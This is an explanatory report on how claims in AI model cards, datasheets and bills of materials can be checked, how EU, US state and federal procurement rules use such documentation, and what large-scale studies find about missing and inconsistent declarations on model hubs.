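# Verifying declared properties of AI models and datasets before release decisions

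## What is a declared property, and what does it mean to verify one?

An AI model reaches its users as a set of files, the largest of which hold the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A dataset is a set of files containing the text, images or records used to train or test a model. Nobody can tell from a weights file which books went into the training or how the model did on its safety tests, so makers state such things in documents published with the files. A declared property is anything the maker states about the model or dataset in these documents, such as a licence, a test score or a warning against medical use, whether or not evidence supports it.

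Companies consult declarations before buying a model or building on one, and regulators consult them to work out which obligations apply. Under some rules, a declared property removes or reduces a safety evaluation that the model would otherwise have to pass. Verifying a declaration means checking it against evidence, which is anything that lets someone other than the maker find out whether the declaration is true. The artifact is the file or set of files that the declaration describes.

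### The documents

A datasheet is a document that describes a dataset. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) took the idea from electronics, where even the simplest capacitor comes with a sheet of operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. It gives a dataset's creators a long list of questions, including why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and whether the people in it consented. The questions were meant to make creators reflect while they could still change course, and to tell later users enough to avoid misuse. Gebru and colleagues worded them to discourage yes-or-no answers and did not want software to fill them in. They also wrote that datasheets are "not intended to serve as verification or proof of a dataset's composition". Datasheets are also called dataset cards, and templates differ in how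 much they require. The template from *Data Cards* (2022) lets creators choose "Unknown" or "To be determined" when reporting how the data came together, so a completed card may not tell a buyer where the data came from.

The model card does the same job for a trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposes a document of one or two pages that states who built the model, which version it is, what it is and isn't for, and how well it performs. Mitchell and colleagues wanted results broken down by group, because researchers had found, only after release, that commercial face recognition systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women. The template also has a section on training data, but a rough description of the data's make-up is enough if the data is proprietary. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity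 of the creator(s) of the card itself", and they doubted that any standard format could soon prevent misleading results, intended or not.

A model is usually one part of a larger system. A chatbot, for instance, combines a model with instructions, filters and a user interface. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Meta, proposed the system card to give an overview of such components, how they interact and how the system uses people's data. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to an engine and places the risk in the whole vehicle. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish system cards for their leading models, and much of the content is safety testing. Microsoft calls its equivalent a Transparency Note, and Google mostly writes model cards.

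An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the code, models and datasets in an AI system. Manufacturers have long kept parts lists, and the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration formalised the idea for software in 2018 (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, *TAIBOM*, 2025). The main purpose of the AI version is security. When someone finds a flaw in a component, an operator with a good list can quickly tell which of its systems contain that component. The most authoritative template is the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *Linee guida G7 12 maggio 2026 trasparenza componenti sistemi di IA* (2026), a voluntary set of minimum fields from the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies. The fields include the model's predecessor, each dataset's origin and licence, and a fingerprint of the files. The agencies add that the list is not sufficient by itself and that operators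 need to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

The information in a bill of materials often has the same source as the information in a model card, although the bill of materials looks more rigorous. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) describes a tool that generated bills of materials for models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and datasets. The tool collected what each repository already held, including the text of the model card, and rearranged it into a standard format. The researchers then checked that each file was readable and had the expected fields. If a maker had typed the wrong licence into the card, the tool would have copied the error and the file would still have passed these checks. Sidhpurwala and colleagues reported incomplete documentation for over half of the site's repositories, so the cards are often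 a poor source.

### Four kinds of declared property

How hard a declaration is to check depends mostly on what it is about. Some properties can be computed from the artifact, so anyone who has the file can work out its format, size or hash. A hash is a short number that a fixed, public procedure computes from a file. One common procedure, SHA-256, always gives 256 bits, whether the file is a one-line note or hundreds of gigabytes of weights. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same hash, so it works as a fingerprint.

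A test score is computable too, with more effort. To recompute a model's accuracy, a checker runs it on all N items of a test and calculates

accuracy = (number of items on which the model's answer matches the expected one) / N.

To recompute a declared score, the checker needs the test items and settings the maker used, and also the weights or some other access to the model. If a company does not release its weights, only people it gives access to can recompute the score.

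Historical properties concern how the artifact was made, such as which data the maker trained on or how much training compute (the number of arithmetic operations) it used. These are harder to check than computable properties because the weights don't record them. Researchers have tried to infer them from the finished model, for example by using its behaviour to guess whether a particular record was in its training data. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *LAMINATOR*, judge such techniques too unreliable for auditing. Evidence of a historical property therefore has to be recorded at the time, as a log, a receipt or a measurement that someone trustworthy made during training, and without such a record the property may be impossible to check.

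A negative property is the absence of something, such as undeclared training data or changes since the tests. One good record of the training is enough to show that a company trained on dataset A, but showing that it trained on nothing else requires a complete record, and completeness is much harder to demonstrate. For example, a company could train on A and keep complete logs of that run, continue training for an hour on dataset B, and then publish the resulting model with only the logs from the first run.

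Duddu and colleagues describe a partial solution called a proof of training, in which the training takes place inside protected hardware that signs one statement containing hashes of the dataset, the training setup, and the finished model. If the finished model's hash matches the file on offer, the model was not trained further after the recorded run. But Dataset A may still contain things that its description omits, and if the training began from an existing model, that earlier model may have been trained on the unrecorded data.

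The declaration "nothing has changed" is similar. Testers can verify it for the weights file alone by comparing hashes, provided they recorded the hash of the file they tested. Comparing hashes is not enough for a whole product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as configurations of a single model, released with different safeguards. Fable, the one for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A safety result for one does not carry over to the other, and if the weights are the same, comparing hashes will not distinguish them. Declarations that a model never does something are even harder to verify, since no test covers every situation. OpenAI notes in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures in its own alignment tests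 "does not establish reliability across settings".

Finally, some declarations are matters of judgement. Mitchell and colleagues illustrated their proposal with a card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. The card recommends the program for "fun applications" and rules out emotion detection. Two competent people could read the same complete and accurate record of the training and disagree about whether these choices are right. A checker can establish who made the judgement, what they knew at the time, and whether the figures they relied on are correct, but whether that counts as verification is debatable. Some declarations that look factual also contain judgements, such as "no material change", which depends on what the maker considers material.

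This ordering applies to the kinds in general, but individual cases can differ. For example, repeating a long safety evaluation may take far more work than reading a well-kept training log.

### What a check can establish

Discussions of verification usually distinguish a prover, who makes the declaration and offers evidence, from a verifier, who decides whether to accept it. In the setting that Duddu and colleagues consider, the prover is a company that trains or runs a model, and the verifier is a regulator, an auditor or a customer with no reason to take the company's word. The company may report a false accuracy or name a dataset it did not use. Roles can change along the supply chain. For example, a customer that accepted a model as verifier becomes the prover when its own regulator asks about the model.

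Checking a declaration may show that the statement is present, that it comes from a known party, that it applies to this artifact, or that it is true. People easily confuse these findings.

The presence of a declaration is the easiest thing to establish, and software can check it. One rule in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) is that no training dataset should enter a registry without a datasheet. This is a sensible way to prevent missing documentation, but a datasheet full of errors would satisfy the rule.

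The verifier needs a digital signature to confirm that a statement comes from a known party. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it shares. Software combines the private key with the document's hash to make the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed the document and that it hasn't changed since. The verifier still needs another way to confirm that the public key belongs to the company, and software engineers have built signing systems for this purpose.

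A statement can be accurate and still not apply to this artifact, usually because it describes a different version. Mitchell and colleagues tested two versions of a classifier that rates how toxic a comment is. Version 1 performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 treated them much more equitably. An accurate card for version 5 would mislead anyone who had downloaded version 1. Including a hash in the card prevents this, because the user can compute the hash of the downloaded file and compare the two. This check requires a trustworthy source for the expected hash. An attacker who can replace the file on a website can often replace the hash printed beside it, so makers put the hash inside a signed statement about the artifact, called an attestation.

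None of this makes the statement true, as a small experiment makes plain. Fisa (2026), in *Caleta*, built a program that checks a model file before running it. An accompanying text file, the manifest, declares the model's name, source, licence, size and hash. For a file a, a declared size b and a declared hash h, the program starts the model only if

|a| = b and SHA256(a) = h.

Fisa ran the program on a compressed version of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). The file had 491,400,032 bytes, the hash matched, and the model started. The manifest gave the licence as Apache-2.0, a common permissive licence. If someone had entered a different licence, the size and hash would still have matched, because the program cannot infer a licence from the file's contents, and Fisa treats the licence as a declaration. A signed manifest, which Fisa's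 program does not yet support, would let a verifier confirm that the licence line is present, who signed it and which file it concerns, but not that the licence is correct.

Such mistakes don't require bad faith. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 appeared on June 9, and the company published corrections two days later. Figures in three sections had been labeled "Mythos" instead of "Fable", and the card had said the model did best on one benchmark at "max" effort when it did best at "high" effort. These errors were small, but they occurred even though the author was known, the document was about the right model, and nobody was better placed to get it right. A signature on the first version would still be valid despite the errors.

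Stronger technical evidence helps verify a declared property but can still fall short of proving it. Hardware can attest that a certain program ran on certain inputs. Duddu and colleagues give the example of differential privacy, a training method that limits how much a model can reveal about any one person's data. An attestation confirms that the company ran its differential privacy code, but it is still valid if the code has a bug. Safronov and colleagues, whose bill of materials includes signed hashes for datasets, code and weights, warn that "trusted" in their sense does not mean secure. The hashes reveal tampering with a dataset after it is signed, but not harmful examples added before then.

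Signatures and hashes are still useful because they prevent an outsider from forging the card or swapping the file unnoticed. A false declaration must then come from the signer, who can be held accountable for it.

### A hospital considers a model

Suppose that a hospital group wants software to draft replies to patients' messages. A small company offers a model for the purpose. It took an open-weight model from another developer and fine-tuned it, that is, trained it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. The company publishes the result with a model card, in which it makes six declarations:

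| | Declaration | Kind of property |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | These weights are the ones we tested | Computable, if the testers recorded a hash |
| (b) | We started from this named base model | Historical |
| (c) | We fine-tuned on this one dataset only, and its licence permits our use | Historical, negative and a legal judgement |
| (d) | The fine-tuning took this much compute | Historical |
| (e) | The model refuses 97% of the requests in a named safety test | Computable |
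| (f) | Nothing material has changed since the test | Negative, with a judgement in "material" |

The company is the prover and the hospital group is the verifier. The group has to decide whether to buy the model and what evidence to ask for first. When it downloads the model, it has the files, the model card and the company's name.

With those, the group can already partly check (e) by running the safety test itself and counting the refusals. For (a), it can compute the hash of the file it downloaded, but it also needs the hash of the file that was tested, preferably from whoever ran the test. If the company supplies both values, a match shows only that the company's own claims are consistent. For (b), (c) and (d), the group depends on records from a training run it did not see. (f) covers more than the file, since the company may also have changed the instructions or filters around the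 model.

The declarations also depend on one another. Suppose the group reruns the safety test and gets 97%, as the card declares. If the company had included the test's questions in the fine-tuning data, the model would have learned to refuse those particular questions, and the rerun would still give 97%. The score would be accurate, but it would be very weak evidence of how the model responds to the messages patients actually send. To rule this out, the group needs to know that the company fine-tuned the model only on the dataset named in (c), and that this dataset does not contain the test's questions.

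## How is documentation used in release and procurement?

Before the hospital group reads the model card, another developer has decided to publish the base model and the small company has decided to sell the model built on it. Documents accompany each decision, but the rules on who must write, read and check them differ a good deal.

### A frontier developer releases a model

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It tests a new model during training and again before release, partly to find out whether the model has dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network. The company compares the results with its safety framework, a standing document that sets out which abilities would be dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them. It then decides whether to release the model. The system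 card comes out at the end of this process, so customers and researchers can use it for their own decisions, but only after the company has made the release decision.

The EU has detailed rules on what a company must document before it decides whether to release a model. The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 describes one way to meet them. According to the research centre CSET (2025), regulators will presume that companies following the Code comply with the Act, which is a strong reason to sign. OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic voiced support when the Code came out, and Meta said it would not sign.

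Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, a company works through four steps before it places a model on the EU market:

1. It identifies the risks, which must include four named ones: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation.
2. It analyses each risk, using tests of the model among other things, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
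3. It compares the results with its own acceptance criteria, leaving a safety margin for errors such as tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do.
4. If a risk is not acceptable, it adds safeguards and starts again.

The company may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable under criteria it writes itself. CSET considers this tolerable because the company must define the criteria in advance and so cannot relax them to suit a particular release. However, the company may update its framework, which weakens this protection. It must record how and why it made the change and send the new version within five business days to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules. If a company loosened a criterion shortly before a release, there would be a record of the change, but the office might not read it until after the release.

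The main document is the Model Report, which the company must create before the model goes on the market. The company uses it to justify its view that the risks are acceptable, list the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold, and describe how it made the decision. The report also includes all test results relevant to the risks, an explanation of how the company ran and scored the tests, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can use these samples to check the scoring, for example by reading an answer scored as a refusal to see whether it was one. The office can ask for more samples, but the company still chooses them, so the office has to trust that the choice was random.

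The AI Office must have access to the report, normally without redactions, by the time the model goes on the market. The only exception is for companies the office considers to be acting in good faith, which may send the full report up to 15 business days late if they send an interim version without delay. The interim version must include the reasons for release and any news that changes the wider risk picture, such as a new training technique, but it can leave out the test results. The office may therefore not see the results behind the release decision until about three weeks after people start using the model.

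The chapter does not require the company to wait for the office's approval, but the office can act afterwards. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by requesting information, demanding access to a model or ordering a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). How often it can look closely depends on its staff. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and warned that existing staff faced constant urgent deadlines.

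Independent evaluators do some testing under the Code. The company must attach any available reports from those who tested the model, and if none took part, it must justify their absence. After release, it must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The company normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Many of these tests will come after the release decision.

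The public sees much less, because a company has to publish a summary of its framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may remove commercially sensitive material. CSET criticised this because outsiders can scrutinise only what companies publish.

A second document applies to a wider group of models. Under the Code's transparency chapter, a company fills in a standard form before release, covering the model's licence, intended uses, training data, computing power and energy use, and keeps it for at least ten years. The AI Office can ask for the form, and so can a downstream provider, meaning a business that builds the model into its own product. The downstream provider should normally receive it within 14 days. The form could help the hospital group's supplier back up its declaration about the base model. But developers of free,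 open-source models without systemic risk do not have to complete it, so the supplier may have no form to request.

In the United States, the states have acted first. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), uses its title phrase to describe the approach of California's SB 53. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies gain powers to verify the companies' claims. Large developers must publish a framework and, before or when they release a new frontier model, a transparency report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. SB 53 allows companies to put this information in a system card, so the card can now fulfil a legal requirement that must be met by release.

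California relies on incident reports due within 15 days, on employees, whom SB 53 protects if they report dangers, and on penalties for materially false statements about catastrophic risk, rather than testing models before release. To prove such a statement false, a state lawyer would need the company's internal records or an insider's account, because the published framework and card would contain the statement but little evidence to test it against.

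New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern and take effect at the start of 2027. The New York law will require large developers to publish their frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, which no other state required when the governor signed the law.

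| Document | Who reads it | Must it exist before release? | Who outside the company checks it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Anyone | California's risk summary, which a card can contain, is due by release | Nobody has to, though researchers can test the released model |
| EU documentation form | The AI Office and downstream providers, on request | Yes | The AI Office, if it asks for the form |
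| EU Model Report | The AI Office | Yes, but the office may receive the full version up to 15 business days later | The AI Office; independent evaluators test the model in many cases |
| Published framework (California, New York, Illinois) | Anyone | It is a standing document about the company, not about one model | State officials, mostly after an incident or complaint; auditors in Illinois from 2028 |

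### An agency buys a model

A buyer can refuse to pay, so it can insist on evidence more easily than the public can. The US federal government has used this power in different ways, through two memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how agencies spend money, and through a contract clause that followed.

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) implements an executive order that calls for language models bought by the government to be truthful and ideologically neutral. When an agency invites offers for a language model, it must request the vendor's acceptable use policy, its model, system or data cards, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad outputs. OMB notes that vendors seldom produce all three kinds of card. An agency may request more if needed, including the vendor's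 bias test results and methods, the standing instructions given to the model, and details of any training that took place outside the United States. OMB advises agencies to avoid requirements that force vendors to disclose sensitive technical data, such as model weights.

The agency has to obtain enough information to determine whether the model follows the two principles, and it can do so entirely by reading what the vendor sends. Agencies often buy through a reseller or get a model inside a larger product. The vendor may then be unable to control the quality of the information because, as OMB acknowledges, the available details depend on whether the original developer is willing to cooperate. The memorandum gives the documents some legal force by saying that agencies should mark the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, which supports ending the contract if a vendor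 refuses to correct a breach.

OMB's earlier memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), requires agencies to test proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable" when they compare offers. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025. The contract must also let the agency keep monitoring and evaluating the system after the purchase, for example every quarter. The agency must use data it has defined itself for its independent evaluations. That data should resemble the data the system will handle in use, and the vendor should not be able to see it.

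The last condition addresses the hospital group's problem with its 97% refusal score, because a vendor cannot train a model on questions it has never seen. The hospital group is not a federal agency, but it could use the same method. It could collect a few hundred past patient messages, remove the personal details, keep the messages from the vendor, and have its own clinicians judge the model's draft replies. This would not prove the 97%, but it would give the group more relevant evidence of how the model responds to its patients.

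OMB also allows the vendor to run the tests. The agency must then watch closely and, if practicable, require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce. This is considerably weaker than testing on the agency's own hidden data, which gives the agency a fresh measurement. A reproducible report is worth more than an ordinary model card only if somebody reproduces it, and the "if practicable" condition may allow a vendor to supply less.

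The memoranda also leave gaps in coverage. The April memorandum excludes national security systems and common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text. The December memorandum covers any language model that an agency procures, including one inside another product, but does not impose a comparable duty to test. An agency could therefore receive a card for a writing assistant and have no obligation to check whether the card is accurate.

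The newest rule is a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for many agencies. It took effect on October 19, 2026, and applies when a language model is a material feature of the purchase and government data goes into or comes out of the model. The government may, but does not have to, run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and it may suspend use at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

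GSA also softened what vendors must promise. A June draft required the contractor to ensure that the model was truthful and neutral. The final version requires the contractor only to use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). An agency can still test whether a model gives accurate answers, but a poor result no longer shows that the vendor broke its promise. To show that, the agency would need evidence of how the vendor designed and trained the model, which is a historical property and much harder to check.

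The clause is stronger on changes after the purchase. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) reports that a contractor must give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a language model. The contractor must also tell the government within seven days of a material change that weakens the model's safeguards, increases bias or makes its answers worse. This turns the last of the hospital group's six declarations, that nothing material has changed, into a continuing obligation with a deadline. The government still relies on the contractor to notice the change and judge whether it is material. A contractor that builds on another company's model may depend on that company to learn of the change.

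Contractors must also vet the subcontractors that handle government data. Legal 500 notes that they can show they have done so with written statements from the subcontractors and existing audit or certification papers. An agency may thus accept a contractor's declaration that rests on a subcontractor's declaration. An audit report would be better evidence if the audit covered the property in question. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* describes a further duty to disclose, after due diligence, whether anyone modified the model at a foreign government's request. A contractor that only licenses the model may have no way to find out, so its disclosure may also rest on another company's declaration.

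European public buyers can use model contract clauses, updated in March 2025 by a procurement community that the Commission supports. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version requires the supplier to provide technical documentation and instructions for use, and lets the buyer audit the supplier's compliance with the terms. Both versions are voluntary, so the buyer has these rights only if it includes them in the contract. Like GSA's right to test, an audit right produces evidence only when someone exercises it.

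A 2024 US health care regulation known as HTI-1 is closer to the hospital group's situation. It requires developers of certified health-record software who supply predictive decision-support models to let users see 31 items of information about each model, including its intended use, the data behind it, how the developer checked it for fairness, and how well it performed. For some items, such as the results of validation on outside data, the software may state that no information is available. The rule leaves any testing to the hospital, and it would not cover a small company that sells its model separately from the certified software. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing these requirements, so a hospital should check whether a final rule has removed them before relying on the list.

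### A developer reuses open weights

Someone who downloads an open-weight model often has no vendor to question and no contract to enforce, only the model's page on a hub such as Hugging Face. The model card on that page begins with metadata that software can read. The uploader fills in fields such as the licence, task, languages, training datasets and base model, and the site uses them to sort and filter models. A developer who filters by "Apache-2.0" sees the models whose uploaders entered that licence.

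A program can choose a model without anyone reading its model card. Suppose a company's software searches for text-generation models with a permissive licence and picks the most downloaded. The company is then using the licence field in place of a legal decision. If the uploader entered the wrong licence, the program may pick a model that the company has no right to use. If the uploader left the field blank, the program will skip the model even if it was the best choice. Uploaders who want users therefore have a reason to fill in the field, but much less reason to check that it is right.

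The base-model field works in a similar way. The site uses it to list a fine-tuned model under its parent. The resulting family tree usually comes from what the uploader typed, though a visitor can easily assume the site worked it out from the weights. Other details on the same page may be computed. For example, the site can read the number of parameters (the individual weights) directly from files in a common format called safetensors. The page shows declared and computed properties side by side, with little to help a newcomer tell them apart.

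Federal rules are lightest for open-source models. Under OMB's December memorandum, an agency that obtains a model under a free, open-source licence does not have to apply the documentation requirements, though it should have a procedure for checking the model before use. FedScoop reports that GSA does not require contractors to pass its rules on foreign control down to the makers of fully open models, whose architecture, weights, code and data are all published, but does require this for models with only published weights. A buyer can easily see whether a developer has published a dataset, but would have to take the developer's word that no other data went into the model or try to repeat the training.

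### Where someone else tests the statement

Of these settings, federal procurement most clearly requires the person relying on a declaration to test the product. Under the EU Code, a frontier developer may have to bring in outside evaluators, but the company makes the release decision and the AI Office can read the report afterwards. On a model hub, anyone may test a downloaded model, and outsiders test popular ones extensively, but nobody has to test a model before its metadata starts to influence what people choose.

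The agency's test covers only the model's behaviour, such as its accuracy or refusals. Unless the agency can obtain records from the developer, it is little better able to check the training data, licence and compute than someone reading a hub page.

The results may not be shared widely either. OMB forbids contracts that would stop an agency from disclosing the vendor's testing methods and results internally, but the memorandum does not require the agency to share them with anyone else. Two agencies might test the same model for similar purposes without learning of each other's findings, and the hospital group, which is outside the government, would have to repeat the testing with its own messages.

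## How complete and accurate is the documentation?

The hospital group depends mostly on its supplier's documents for information about the base model, training data, licence and compute. These documents can fail in three ways. A declaration is missing if the maker never made it or did not put it where people look. Two declarations are inconsistent if they disagree, for example if a model's licence label allows something that its dataset's label forbids. A declaration is false if it does not match what the maker did or the rights the maker had.

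Researchers have counted missing declarations across millions of models and inconsistent declarations across hundreds of thousands of supply chains. Nobody has a comparable count of false declarations, because nearly all of these studies compare documents with each other rather than with what happened in training.

### Missing declarations

Early studies counted how many models had a card. In *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023) found that 39.62% of the 55,280 models and 28.48% of the 6,758 datasets on Hugging Face in July 2022 had non-empty cards.

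Newer studies look at particular metadata fields. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, collected the metadata of all 1,922,385 models on the site on August 8, 2025. Uploaders had named training datasets for 136,890 of them, or 7.1%, and a base model for 29.6%. *TensorDex* (2026), a paper about storing models compactly, reports a March 2026 scan of 2,751,212 repositories, of which only 25.8% had information about the model's family. The rate depended heavily on popularity, with the information missing for 54.3% of the most downloaded fifth of models and more than 88% of those below the 40th percentile of downloads.

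Popularity probably also explains why another study found a much higher figure for datasets. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* reports that 39.35% of the generated bills of materials name a dataset, but it covers only the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, about 3.3% of the 2,942,466 public models the researchers started with. If 7.1% of all models on the site still named datasets, that would be about 209,000 models. The 38,542 popular ones would be less than a fifth of these, and the rate among the remaining models would be about 6%, so the two figures are compatible. Method may add to the difference, because the 7.1% comes from a single metadata field, whereas the generated bills may include datasets mentioned elsewhere in the repository. The hospital group's supplier is a small company, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to its model.

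Other fields were emptier, even for these popular models:

| Information | Share of the 97,940 bills of materials that contain it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Link to a paper | 13.50% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| A description with real content | 0.22% |
| Intended use | 0% |

The zero for intended use almost certainly comes from the tool, since Lang Oreamuno and colleagues had found a section with that title in 52.4% of the 378 cards they sampled. The description figure is more worrying, because nearly every bill had some text in that field but only 211 had more than a placeholder.

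An empty field also does not prove that the maker withheld the information. In *ES-Trace*, Xu, Wang and Tan (2026) measured how much an auditor misses by reading only the model card. For 26 code-writing models from 10 publishers, they looked for evidence on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, such as consent, licensing, privacy, workers' pay and emissions. They read the cards and the documents the cards pointed to, including technical papers, dataset cards and code repositories, 77 documents in all. For each document and aspect, a language model answered five yes-or-no questions, from whether the document mentions the aspect to whether it provides something an outsider could verify. The score was the number of yeses before the first no. People also scored 230 of these cases, and the model gave the same score about 76% of the time.

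The cards alone averaged 1.77 out of 5, and 55% of the combinations of model and aspect scored zero. With the linked documents, the average rose to 2.82 and the share of zeros fell to 34%. All 26 cards left the field for carbon emissions empty, though several of the technical papers reported emissions. A tool that generates bills of materials listed energy consumption as missing for OLMo 2, a model from the research institute Ai2, but the paper the tool had linked to gives 131 megawatt-hours for the main training run. Some gaps remained even with everything included. The average for working conditions, for example, rose only from 0.15 to 0.54.

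The training-data metadata field named no datasets for 17 of the 26 models. It was filled in for six models fine-tuned to follow instructions, but for five of them it listed only the fine-tuning data, not the far larger body of text used in initial training. For four of these five, the researchers could find the earlier data by following the base-model links back through one to three models. For the fifth, IBM's Granite 20B, the base-model link pointed to the model itself. The hospital group's supplier might likewise name its one fine-tuning dataset accurately and still leave the group to find out what went into the base model.

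### Labels without the licence

A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache-2.0, lets anyone use, change and redistribute a work, usually provided they include the licence text and copyright notice. Jewitt and colleagues checked whether repositories labelled with such a licence also contained its text.

Researchers built 124,278 supply chains, each linking a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that uses the model. They confirmed the last link by checking the application's code for commands that load the model. They kept the 28,724 chains in which all three parts were labelled with one of three common permissive licences. They then used software to search the files for the licence text, accepting a match of 90% or more.

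| | Number checked | Lack the full licence text | Have both the text and a copyright notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 96.5% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 95.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 8.1% | 74.2% |

The search may have missed some licences in files with unusual names, but it found 93.6% of those found by full scans, so missed files could not explain a gap of more than 95%. Large organisations make the same omissions. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 of the most followed organisations on the site, only seven had both the text and the notice.

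These labels may well be what the uploaders intended, so the documentation is incomplete but not necessarily false. Still, an application developer cannot pass on a licence text and copyright notice that the model's repository never contained, and Jewitt and colleagues argue that reuse may then fall outside the licence. They are not lawyers and do not claim to settle the question for any particular model. Even among models with complete licence documents, only 121 of 2,104 links to applications preserved the copyright notice.

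Hugging Face's design is a likely cause. GitHub projects conventionally keep a licence file beside the code, while Hugging Face puts the licence in the card's metadata. Its policy also asks for the file but does not enforce this. Jewitt and colleagues call the result "permissive washing", which sounds deliberate, but they examined labels and files and did not measure intent.

### What frontier developers disclose

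Most frontier models are not available for download, so their documentation needs a different kind of study. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their leading model and how they build and sell it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, scored 13 companies. It was still the latest edition in October 2026, according to the Brazilian news report *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (Exame, 2026).

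The average was about 41 points. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, and how people use the models after release. They published many test results but often too little about the methods for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. The hospital group's 97% refusal score has the same problem, and buying from a much larger supplier apparently would not avoid it.

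The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was about a third lower than the 2024 average of 58, partly because the researchers had changed the indicators and raised the standard for several of them. The index also reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a transparency report, down from 74%. These reports had raised the 2024 scores because companies used them to publish new information. Some of the fall does reflect reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, for instance, reported a training compute of 6 × 10²³ operations in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

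*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the documents for five frontier models with 100 model cards from Hugging Face. The frontier documents were longer but differed in emphasis. OpenAI's for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety testing, Meta's for Llama 4 covered its environmental footprint, and Google's for Gemini 3 had detailed sections on training data and architecture. Together, the documents and cards used 947 different section titles, including 97 for information about how to use a model. This makes it hard for buyers to compare two products and for software to extract the same fact from both. More than 90% of the Hugging Face cards covered architecture and test metrics, while about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially.

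The researchers also scored 50 models against their own checklist. A program searched the web for each topic, and three language models voted on whether the results were detailed, superficial or absent. The largest gap was in tests for deceptive behaviour, where the models together lost 148 of a possible 200 points. Some of the 50 were vision models, for which such a test may make little sense, so part of that loss may not reflect poor documentation.

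Comparing vendors by such scores requires knowing what each checklist measures. Mamirov and colleagues scored xAI at about 80%, among the best developers, whereas the Stanford index ranked it joint last. The Mamirov checklist gives 45% of its weight to safety tests and dangerous abilities and 15% to data, and it counts any information about a model that a web search can find. The index covers much more about where the data came from, who worked on it, how much compute the company used and what happened after release. A company that publishes long safety results but little about its training can therefore score well on the checklist and badly on the index.

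### Why makers leave things out

Documentation may be incomplete for reasons other than secrecy. Mamirov and colleagues point out that thorough documentation takes staff time and requires engineers, safety teams and communications teams to work together, which they often do not. The templates, including model cards, datasheets and system cards, also overlap, and there is no agreed list of what they must contain. A developer may therefore publish a fact in a technical paper but leave the matching field in the card empty, as many of the code-model developers did.

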